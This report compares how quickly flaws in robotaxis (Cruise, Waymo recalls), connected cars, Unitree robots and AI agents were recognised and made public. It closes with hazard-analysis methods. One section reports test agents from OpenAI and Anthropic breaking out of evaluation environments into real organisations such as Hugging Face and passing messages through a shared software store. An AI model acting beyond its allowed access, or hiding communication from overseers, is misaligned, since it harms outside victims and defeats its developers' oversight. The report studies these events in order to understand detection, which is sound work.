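Cruise employees learned of the dragging within hours. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that reviewed the company's conduct, more than 100 of them knew before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings, employees tried to show officials the full video but did not mention the dragging aloud, and a poor connection interrupted the playback. Journalists saw a version that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made the dragging public on 24 October,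 when it suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise withdrew all its driverless cars two days later, 23 days after the meetings. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

### Waymo in freeway construction zones, 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Five months later its cars started driving into closed construction zones, and in June 2026 it recalled 3,871 cars. A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update or a limit on where they may go, so they don't have to visit a garage.

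The main record is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote and the regulator, NHTSA, published. An investigator would start with its chronology, which gives the first events, the committee meetings and the decision to recall. The production dates of the affected software may indicate when the flaw entered the design. The investigator would then check for NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall and for amended versions of the report, since companies often add the repair dates later. Finally, they would look outside the filings for earlier events that the company left out.

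| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 11 April |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp closure signs in Phoenix and enters a planned construction zone | 0 |
| 19 April | Five more entries in Phoenix | 8 |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its review, which leads to freeway restrictions | 9 |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | 37 |
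| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again, until Waymo finds and addresses the causes | 38 |
| 1 June | Waymo's Safety Board asks for more information | 51 |
| 8 June | The board decides on a recall | 58 |
| 12 or 17 June | Waymo reports the recall to NHTSA | 62 or 67 |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the cars | 66 |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume | 75 |
| 29 June | All affected cars have the update | 79 |

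The recognition delay was nine days, measured from the first entry. If a single car passing a sign was too little to act on, and the warning came with the five entries of 19 April, the delay was one day. Both figures are short compared with the 23 days at Cruise. The filing gives the date of the committee's first meeting but not of the restrictions that followed, so cars may have stayed on the freeways somewhat longer.

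Waymo acted promptly, but its first action did not solve the problem. It lifted its April restrictions after introducing what it called "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of freeway closures. The Bay Area cars then entered construction zones by a different route, driving between cones from the next lane. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A better list of planned closures would not correct the first fault. The second round of entries came 28 days after the committee first met, and the decision to recall took another 21 days.

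Waymo's amended report of 2 July, also published by NHTSA, describes a more substantial repair. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

Some of the dates are uncertain. The published report gives its submission date as 17 June, but NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, gives 12 June. Waymo may have notified the regulator first and completed the form later, which would fit the five working days US rules allow. News reports can also be less exact than the filings. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return to freeways in July, while Waymo gives 25 June.

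The design date is harder to establish. The filing lists production dates from 17 March 2022, but these seem to reflect when the oldest affected system was built, long before the company carried passengers on freeways. A possible early warning came on 16 April 2024, when six Waymo cars got stuck on a closed road leading to a freeway ramp, as The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reported. It seems unreasonable to count the delay from that night, which would make it 734 days, because the first car had not driven through a construction zone at speed. It had pulled over among the cones and could not find another route without using the freeway. The incident did show that cones and closed ramps could confuse the cars, and a careful analyst might have added freeway closures to the list of things to test.

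The public learned of the problem in May, after Waymo first acted on it but before the recall. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes his robotaxi speeding through a construction zone with police chasing it.

### School buses and a flooded road

It is much clearer when the fault behind Waymo's December 2025 recall was introduced. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had programmed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.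 The older rule had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed, so this is a real case of emergent behaviour.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected what the company later identified as the first such event. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October the Field Safety Committee approved an urgent update. The engineers had started work before then, on a date the filing does not give, so the delay was at most 38 days. The cars received the update between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

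Other people had noticed sooner. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May, three months before the faulty release. Either the earliest cases had another cause or Waymo's account is incomplete. The filing mentions "increased rates" of passing buses, which suggests that some cars had passed them before the release. Counting from May gives a delay of five or six months. A local television station also broadcast video of one case in September, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a media report. The problem was therefore public before Waymo's first dated action.

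The update did not end the violations. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that school-bus cameras in the city recorded another on 19 December. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* includes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The regulator's count shows that the repair was incomplete, but the repair may still have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period after the repair lasted almost a year, so even a much lower rate could produce more violations.

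Waymo acted fastest on flooding. On 20 April 2026, the day the committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries, an empty car in San Antonio detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted its cars the same day, through weather rules and map changes, and decided on a recall four days later. If this was the first warning, the recognition delay was zero days. But the restrictions were an interim measure, and NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended report describing the final remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

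### The November recalls

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, one of them over cars entering closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the filing, which lists at least eight such cases between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, 36 days after the start of that period, Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Waymo filed the recall 13 days after the software change.

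The November recall repeats an earlier problem. In June, Waymo described cars that failed to recognise construction zones, and in November it described cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The cars had all received the June repair 94 days before 1 October. The new entries into closed lanes may have a different technical cause, but the hazard to construction workers behind the cones is the same. The November recall also covers Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not.

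Three Waymo cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic the next day. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the department's reason, "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere.

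The other November recall concerned police hand signals and was unlike any of the earlier recalls described here. A Waymo car stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to, but when passing traffic hid the officer, the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a second-hand summary of the filing, dates the collision to 8 May and the first updates to mid-September, about 130 days later. Waymo finished the updates on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Engineers must have started on the repair before September, so Waymo recognised the problem in less than 130 days, but the recall came 195 days after the crash.

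On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, wrongly predicted the movement of another vehicle in Las Vegas and collided with it. Zoox paused its driverless service after this single collision and had recalled the software on 270 vehicles by early May.

### Whether quick fixes failed

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that Waymo responded to problems with school buses, floods and construction zones by making hurried repairs and carrying on, and that more incidents followed each time. He thinks a company that put safety first would have begun an urgent review on 11 April, without waiting for five more cars to make the same mistake. He also objects that every recall came only after prominent news stories, although he concedes that this does not prove the stories caused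 the recalls.

Waymo describes the same events as a sign that its process works. In June it told Reuters that it had "identified an area of improvement" and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while it made changes (quoted in Geo News, *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue*, 2026). In November it called its two new recalls "standard steps" in testing and refining its technology.

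The evidence on construction zones favours Koopman. Waymo acted in April, June and early November, and its cars entered closed lanes again after each action. Koopman wrote months before the November entries, so he was not simply picking out failures in hindsight. The rate of entries could have fallen if Waymo's cars were driving many more freeway miles by then, but the company would need to publish its freeway mileage to show this.

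His accusation is weaker on floods. The filing lists one event and a decision to recall four days later, whereas he described a recall that followed several events over weeks or months. The pauses in May do support his more general point that it is hard to keep cars away from a hazard by tracking it on a map. Water can cover a road before anyone updates the map, and a construction crew can move its cones overnight.

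Koopman's standard for 11 April also has a drawback. Waymo's fleet was already covering two million miles a week in 2025, and it would rarely operate if every odd manoeuvre stopped it. But a car driving at speed into a place where people may be working on foot seems serious enough to justify an urgent review, which is much less disruptive than a halt. The filing does not show whether anybody at Waymo looked at the first entry before 20 April.

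### What crash rates can settle

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend on finding human drivers who cover comparable roads. NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that the cars are safer, but Ars Technica often republishes the newsletter's articles, so this may amount to one independent check. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) draws on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. The number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year because the company put more cars on the road. If a fleet drives four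 times as far and has three times as many crashes, for example, its crash rate falls by a quarter.

The claim about injuries is fairly convincing, since even a large error in the comparison would not eliminate the benefit. There is much less evidence about deaths. By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so about two deaths would be expected if humans had driven that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

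A low injury rate does not refute Koopman's charge either, because the eleven entries into closed lanes in October and November caused no collisions and so added nothing to the crash rate. Koopman and Widen's warning about managing risk only in total applies here, since Waymo's cars can be safer than human drivers overall but worse around cones. Nobody seems to have published how often human drivers enter closed lanes, which is the figure needed to settle whether Waymo's cars are worse there.

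### The signals that revealed each problem

The flaw at Uber came to light only after a death, and the one at Cruise only after a serious injury. Most of Waymo's problems became known through events in which nobody was hurt, perhaps because a larger fleet produces more near misses and more people film them. The table counts from the earliest plausible warning and gives a range where the choice of starting point matters.

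| Case | Warning date | First dated action | Delay | Public date | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian in Tempe | 13 March 2018, in general terms | 19 March 2018 | 6 days | 19 March 2018 | Employee's email, then a fatal collision |
| Cruise, dragging | 3 October 2023 | 26 October 2023 | 23 days | 24 October 2023 | Collision with serious injury |
| Zoox, misjudged vehicle | 8 April 2025 | April or early May 2025 | Under a month | May 2025 | Collision |
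| Waymo, school buses | May or 22 September 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 38 days to 6 months | September 2025 | School reports, company monitoring and television video |
| Waymo, flooded road | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 0 days | By May 2026 | One car entering water |
| Waymo, construction zones | 11 or 19 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 1 to 9 days | May 2026 | Repeated entries, then a passenger's account |
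| Waymo, police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | Mid-September 2026 | Up to about 130 days | November 2026 | Collision |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 36 days | November 2026 | Repeated entries after an earlier repair |

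## How security flaws in cars, robots and software agents came to light

Passengers and police could see Waymo's cars drive into construction zones, but a security flaw is usually invisible until someone looks for it or an attacker uses it. The four dates still apply, but the warning date here is the first day someone other than an attacker finds the flaw, or a trace of an intrusion, and could tell the developer. An attacker may have known about the flaw earlier, but that knowledge doesn't help anyone else, and its date is rarely recorded.

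Researchers who find a vulnerability often keep it quiet for some months so that the developer can fix it before attackers learn of it. A long gap between warning the developer and publishing can therefore mean that the researchers and the developer cooperated, or that the developer did nothing while the researchers waited.

### Cars from the first demonstrations to the Jeep recall

In 2010, Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, published *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*. They plugged a computer into an ordinary car's diagnostic socket and found that they could disable the brakes or stop the engine, whatever the driver did. A common reply was that anyone already inside a car could just as easily cut the brake lines.

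The same group answered that objection a year later in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), in which Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues took control of a car without touching it, including over its built-in mobile phone connection. Neither paper named the car. In 2015 Wired magazine identified it as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala and reported that the researchers had told General Motors in the spring of 2010. The company took nearly five years to protect the affected cars fully, though it recognised the problem sooner and tried partial measures in the meantime. Its head of product security later conceded that it had not been well organised to deal with the problem. Owners learned only after the repair that the research concerned their cars.

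Two cases between these papers and the Jeep recall show how much the date a flaw becomes public depends on who controls publication. In 2012 three European academics, Verdult, Garcia and Ege, worked out how to defeat a chip used in many makes of car to stop thieves starting the engine without the key. Volkswagen obtained an injunction from an English court in June 2013, and their paper did not appear until August 2015. In the other case, the German motoring club ADAC found that outsiders could unlock some BMWs remotely, and BMW repaired 2.2 million cars over the air before announcing the flaw in January 2015.

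In 2013 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two American security researchers, controlled a Toyota and a Ford through a cable. Toyota responded that its security work concentrated on remote attacks. In 2014 the two compared a range of models without testing them and ranked the Jeep Cherokee among the easiest to attack. They then bought one, and that October they told its maker, Fiat Chrysler, about a weakness in the entertainment system. They kept the company informed as they found that the weakness reached further than they had thought.

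Fiat Chrysler released a software fix on 16 July 2015. Five days later, Wired published an account of the two men remotely interfering with a Jeep while a journalist drove it on a motorway. On 24 July the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles, a figure also given in Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. BMW had updated its cars over the air, but Fiat Chrysler could not do this with the recalled vehicles, so owners had to visit a dealer or install the new software from a USB stick.

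Counted from October 2014, the first repair for owners took about nine months. But Fiat Chrysler told regulators that a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a product, had identified the open connection in January 2014, 18 months before the recall. Some work on newer cars seems to have begun well before July 2015, so the recognition delay in the strict sense may have been short and the delay in protecting cars already on the road long. The company's engineers could also have read the 2011 paper, which concerned another maker's car. IRGC's definition of emerging risk counts such knowledge as available, but Flage and Aven's may not. Publication probably caused the recall, since the company had known about the weakness for a year and a half and acted on that scale within three days of the article.

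### What the vulnerability records add

Famous demonstrations don't reliably show where most flaws are. In *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, Basu and Staron (2025) searched the United States' National Vulnerability Database for car-related words, removed false matches by hand and sorted the rest by the component at fault. They found 1,663 vulnerabilities from 2018 to September 2024. The table combines their yearly counts, which add up to 1,660.

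| Year of record | Chips and embedded software | External applications | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 134 | 9 | 32 | 175 |
| 2019 | 334 | 3 | 26 | 363 |
| 2020 | 226 | 11 | 58 | 295 |
| 2021 | 209 | 41 | 47 | 297 |
| 2022 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 239 |
| 2023 | 22 | 53 | 99 | 174 |
| 2024 (to September) | 1 | 38 | 78 | 117 |

External applications include phone apps, charging software and the systems of car rental firms and dealers. Their share of the records rose from about 6% in 2018–2021 to 32% in 2022–2024. Basu and Staron conclude that weaknesses have moved from the car's own chips to the software around it.

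Much of that movement comes from the chip column. Basu and Staron attribute the 2019 peak to many reports about chips from one supplier, Qualcomm. Without the chip column, the share of external applications still rises, but far less, from 28% to 41%. The fall from 209 chip flaws to one in three years also looks too steep to reflect better engineering alone. The search depended on car-related words in each flaw's description, so a supplier's flaws would have disappeared from the count if it merely stopped mentioning its car products there. The fall in chip reports also brought down the total after 2019, while reports outside the chip column rose from 41 in 2018 to 152 in 2023.

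Basu, Staron and three colleagues returned to the subject in a study published in the *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. They examined 413 flaws reported between 2022 and September 2024, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. The earlier study had 530 for the same period, which shows how much the total depends on what counts as car software. External applications were the largest group, at 36.2% of the 413. New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* puts this at nearly three times the proportion in earlier research, which covered 2010 to 2019 and used a different method. The team therefore applied that older method to the newer records as well, and the external share still rose, as TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir* explains. It is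 therefore fairly certain that the share has grown.

The evidence is much less clear on whether the flaws are becoming more serious. Centrum.cz reports from the 2026 study that the share rated critical grew from 5% in 2019 to 16% in 2023. OODA Loop's *Car Cybersecurity Study Shows Drop in Critical Vulnerabilities Over Past Decade* (2023) instead reports an overall fall, from 25% in 2016 to 10% in 2018 and 12% in 2022. The two series cover different years and different collections of flaws, and neither measures attacks. Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik* reports that only 17 car-related flaws from the period of the 2026 study appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

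The number of documented flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. Researchers at Télécom SudParis, a French engineering school, scanned the operating systems inside current cars and found 1,203 documented flaws in Automotive Grade Linux but only eight in Eclipse S-CORE, a smaller system built for safety. Help Net Security's *The automotive software vulnerabilities hiding in your dashboard* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the amount of software in each system and partly to the greater number of researchers who examine popular open systems. An assessor who preferred Eclipse S-CORE because it had fewer documented flaws might be choosing the system that the fewest people had studied.

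The main drawback of these records for a study of delay is that they show when a flaw was published, but not when it entered the product or when the maker first heard of it. In a separate study, *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software*, Basu analysed 180 flaws in car chips, examined how long repairs took, and identified critical modules with prolonged delays. Repair times are more useful for studying delay, but they are still counted from when a flaw was reported, so they leave out the months or years before anybody looked for it.

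The move towards cloud services means that researchers can find some flaws without a car, whereas Miller and Valasek needed a Jeep. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) describes how, in 2022, researchers reached the internal systems of several carmakers over the internet and retrieved location histories for thousands of vehicles. In December 2024 it emerged that location data from about 800,000 Volkswagen Group cars had been open to anyone who found it. Security specialists discovered the exposure after an informant's tip, according to GSMinfo's *У сучасних автомобілів знайшли небезпечне слабке місце*, and the leak was closed with no confirmed misuse. Testing the cars themselves would not have revealed either problem.

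### Robots that researchers could buy

The Chinese company Unitree sells four-legged and humanoid robots cheaply enough for small teams to buy one and take it apart. This is probably why so much published work on robot security concerns Unitree. The focus on Unitree does not show that its competitors' robots are safer.

In March 2025 two independent researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, revealed that Unitree's Go1 robot dog connected itself to a remote-access service called CloudSail. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) describes this as a continuous link to the manufacturer's servers that could give outsiders access without the operator's knowledge. The Go1 had been on sale since 2021, nearly four years before the disclosure. Unitree switched the service off and said the Go1 was a discontinued product.

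That September the same pair, Makris and Finisterre, published a more serious flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree models, some of which had been on sale for about two years. One compromised robot could pass the attack on to others nearby. The researchers said that they had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped answering in July. At the end of September, after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the repairs. By the researchers' account, the recognition delay could have been as long as four months, but it may have been shorter because Unitree could have started work without telling them.

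*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), also from September 2025, examined a Unitree G1, a humanoid that had been on sale for about 16 months. Mayoral-Vilches dismantled the robot, copied its files and monitored its network traffic. He found that it was sending audio, video and data about its surroundings and joints to external servers without notifying the user. Its encryption had two layers and some original ideas, but it relied on keys that never changed, so he could decrypt protected configuration files on another computer. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, and he ends by recommending the kind of AI security tools that the company develops. That gives him a reason to stress the danger, though another team with a G1 could check the files and traffic he describes.

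The data transmission does not fit the four dates well. A weak key can be an oversight, but somebody at Unitree presumably designed the connection to the servers, so the company would have known about it from the start and only its customers found out late. An assessor who asks a developer only about mistakes would miss a risk like this, and should also ask which of the product's functions would surprise its users.

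There is little research on four-legged robots. Sabouri's survey began with 847 database records and ended with 130 publications. He classed only 15 of these as peer-reviewed work validated on a four-legged robot. Most of the rest came from neighbouring fields such as drones and driverless cars, or from company documents and vulnerability notices. (His three classes add up to 131, so one publication seems to have been counted twice.) He argues that findings from other fields should be applied with care, because a legged robot must balance constantly. A 50-millisecond delay in the data link would barely affect a wheeled robot but can make a legged one fall on a staircase. A 50 kg machine moving at 3 m/s also has 225 joules of kinetic energy, enough to injure someone badly.

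Sabouri also compares how manufacturers issue credentials. Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own key, while Unitree's machines have had credentials that worked across a fleet. If the example fleet's 200 robots share a maintenance password, a researcher or thief who opens one of them has found a flaw in all 200.

Mayoral-Vilches cites another survey, which found no publicly documented major cyberattack on a humanoid. He treats the lack of incidents as a reason to examine real machines, because theory alone would not have predicted what he found in the G1. Attackers have also had little to gain with so few humanoids in use, so the lack of recorded attacks is no better evidence of security than the quiet period after a software release.

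### Software agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents, which are language models that can run programs and use networks on their own, had broken into real organisations during tests. The tests were meant to measure how well the agents could attack computer systems in closed environments. The break-ins were security incidents for the victims but closer to safety problems for the developers, whose own systems had gone beyond the limits of a test without anyone intending to attack a real organisation.

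| Event | When it happened | When and how the developer noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents use a shared software store to exchange messages | May 2026 | Before the July breach, in Axios' account | By 26 August |
| OpenAI: agents compromise the same store | Early July | Early July, through an outage | By 26 August |
| OpenAI: intrusion at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19–20 July, through its own investigation and a call to the victim | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
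| Anthropic: intrusions at three organisations | From April | 23–24 July, through a review of old test records | 30 July |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was the first to disclose that autonomous agents had attacked it. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents they were.

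OpenAI did not know either. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was among those affected. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on Artifactory, the store that supplied its test environment with software, and began to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Each had held part of the evidence for four days. If Hugging Face had kept quiet until it finished its inquiry, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

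OpenAI began its investigation on 19 July, ten days after the attack started, but there were earlier signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, in May the agents unexpectedly used Artifactory to communicate with one another, and in early July they caused an outage by compromising it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these events as warnings. If the May event counts as the first warning, the delay was seven to eleven weeks.

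That figure depends on what counts as the first action, because OpenAI seems to have responded to the outage. CyberScoop reports that its evaluations resumed on 7 July, so they had been paused. The agents then got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Waymo's first response to the construction zones similarly addressed one cause of failure but not another. If the pause counts as the first action, the recognition delay was roughly five to nine weeks measured from May, and only days measured from the outage.

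Outsiders have had limited means of checking this. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what happened in May and early July, which matters most for judging the delay, therefore rests on OpenAI's own report. For the days the independent analysis covered, METR found that about 700 agents had taken part, when people had previously thought that one or two were responsible, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

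Anthropic's three incidents are the clearest example of events that a company found only by going back to old records. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest happened in April and that Anthropic started its review after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. By its own account, Anthropic began reading the records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents a day later. It notified the organisations on 27 July. Anthropic had held evidence of the first intrusion for 84 to 113 days, depending on the day in April, before it began the search, which took about two days.

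Random checks would probably never have found the affected runs, because there were so few. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, from Lowenstein Sandler, reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that mattered. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic found them because it knew to search for signs that a model had reached the internet from inside a closed test, as PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) describes. It could have run the same search in May, since internet access is an obvious thing to check for when a test is supposed to have none, but it did so only after another company's accident.

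Axios reports that Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had broken into real systems during pre-release testing. News of such incidents came in July and August, but Anthropic's go back to April, so the timing of the news reflects when companies looked for incidents and disclosed them. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. A wider pattern is still possible, since companies that have not searched their old test records may have had incidents they don't know about.

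### Who looked, who had access and who had reason to publish

Outsiders found the best-known flaws in cars and nearly all the published ones in Unitree's robots. They could do this because they could buy the products. They also had reasons to publish, since academics need papers and consultants such as Mayoral-Vilches gain customers from striking discoveries. The makers had less to gain from publishing. General Motors repaired its cars without telling the owners, and Volkswagen went to court to stop a paper from being published.

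A steady stream of researchers has looked for security flaws in cars since 2010, and recorded flaws reached hundreds a year at their peak. Only a handful of teams have examined legged and humanoid robots, most of them working on a single manufacturer's products.

Outsiders had less access to the software agents than to the cars and robots. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could have bought the test environment or read its logs, and some of the agents were internal models that customers never used, so only the developers and the victims had any evidence. Hugging Face had reason to publish because it needed to warn its users and get help identifying the attacker. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary, although once it had told three organisations that its models had broken into their systems, it could hardly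 have relied on them to stay silent.

Developers of cars, robots and software agents had early evidence of the flaws. Fiat Chrysler had its penetration test, Unitree had the researchers' messages, and the AI companies had their logs. Publication by a magazine, a pair of researchers or another company usually prompted the visible response. BMW is an exception, and there are likely many more that outsiders haven't heard of.

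The example fleet would resemble the agents more than the cars, because outsiders can't buy its robots or read its logs. A researcher could study one of the 200 robots only by stealing it or asking the developer for access. Unless the developer invites outsiders to look for flaws, through a disclosure programme or a paid test, the first one to examine a robot closely will probably have no intention of reporting what they find.

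## Analysing hazards before the design is fixed

Few outsiders can examine the example fleet's robots, so the developer has to look for most of their flaws itself. This is cheapest at the concept stage, when the robot exists only in drawings and nobody has ordered the cameras. Engineers have several established methods for this work, which they call hazard analysis. The methods differ mainly in whether the analyst starts from a part that breaks, a function that departs from what its designers intended, or a command that is dangerous in the circumstances.

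### Losses, operating conditions and control

An analysis begins with a list of losses, the outcomes that the developer and the people around the robots would not accept. For the fleet, these might be death or injury, damage to property, and people losing the safe use of a pavement or crossing. The rest of the analysis covers only what could lead to a listed loss, so if the list omits the last item, nobody will have a reason to analyse robots that block dropped kerbs.

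The analyst then sets out the operating conditions, preferably by walking the routes and writing down conditions that someone else could check, such as roads up to 8 m wide with speed limits up to 50 km/h, with or without traffic lights. (The fleet's figures here are invented.) A marketing plan is a poor substitute. One that promises deliveries "throughout the inner city, all year round" only describes the customers the company wants. It gives no road widths, speed limits or temperatures, so an analyst cannot work out from it how long a crossing takes or how fast the cars will be going. It may also leave out places without customers, such as the main road between the depot and the first delivery street. Even a careful list is hard to confirm. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call the validation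 of operating conditions an open research question.

The third step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. In the fleet, a remote assistant sends instructions through the cloud service to the robot's computer, which commands the motors and brakes. The cameras and satellite positioning send data to the computer, and video travels back to the assistant. Higher up, the diagram shows the manager who decides how many assistants are on shift and the team that sends out software updates.

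This diagram can be useful in itself. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) includes one for a cooling system at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland, and industry experts considered it the most useful part of the analysis. It combined information from many documents, and specialists from different fields could discuss it together. A similar diagram might have helped the fleet's safety, security and operations staff notice that a jammed data link could strand a robot on a railway.

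With these three things in place, the analyst can look for hazards. For road crossings, the main hazards are a robot in the path of a vehicle that cannot avoid it, and a robot that blocks pedestrians, who then walk into traffic to get around it.

### Starting from a part that breaks

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and traces the causes and effects of each failure. For example, water in the housing of a robot's camera might turn the image black, and the robot would then be unable to detect cars. Many analysts also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

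Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) gives the example of a tank with two pumps, either of which can supply enough water. Each pump can fail in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 minimal combinations that stop the water. If each of the eight causes had a probability of 1%, each pump would have about a 4% chance of failing, and the chance of both failing would be about 0.16%. The 0.16% comes from multiplying the two pumps' probabilities, which is valid only if the pumps fail independently.

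These methods suit hardware that engineers know well. Teikari notes that FMEA offers no guidance on how to identify failure modes. The result therefore depends on the analysts' experience, and nobody has much experience of a new kind of sensor. Both methods also tend to miss accidents in which nothing breaks. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes a controller that shuts down a reactor whenever the pressure passes a limit. Operators expect the pressure to pass that limit during start-up and consider it acceptable, but the controller still shuts the reactor down, with every component working as its designers intended.

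### Starting from a deviation

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team goes through the design function by function and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each one. For each deviation this produces, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. The guide words make the team consider possibilities that it might otherwise skip. A HAZOP takes a lot of time and, by Teikari's estimate, at least four people.

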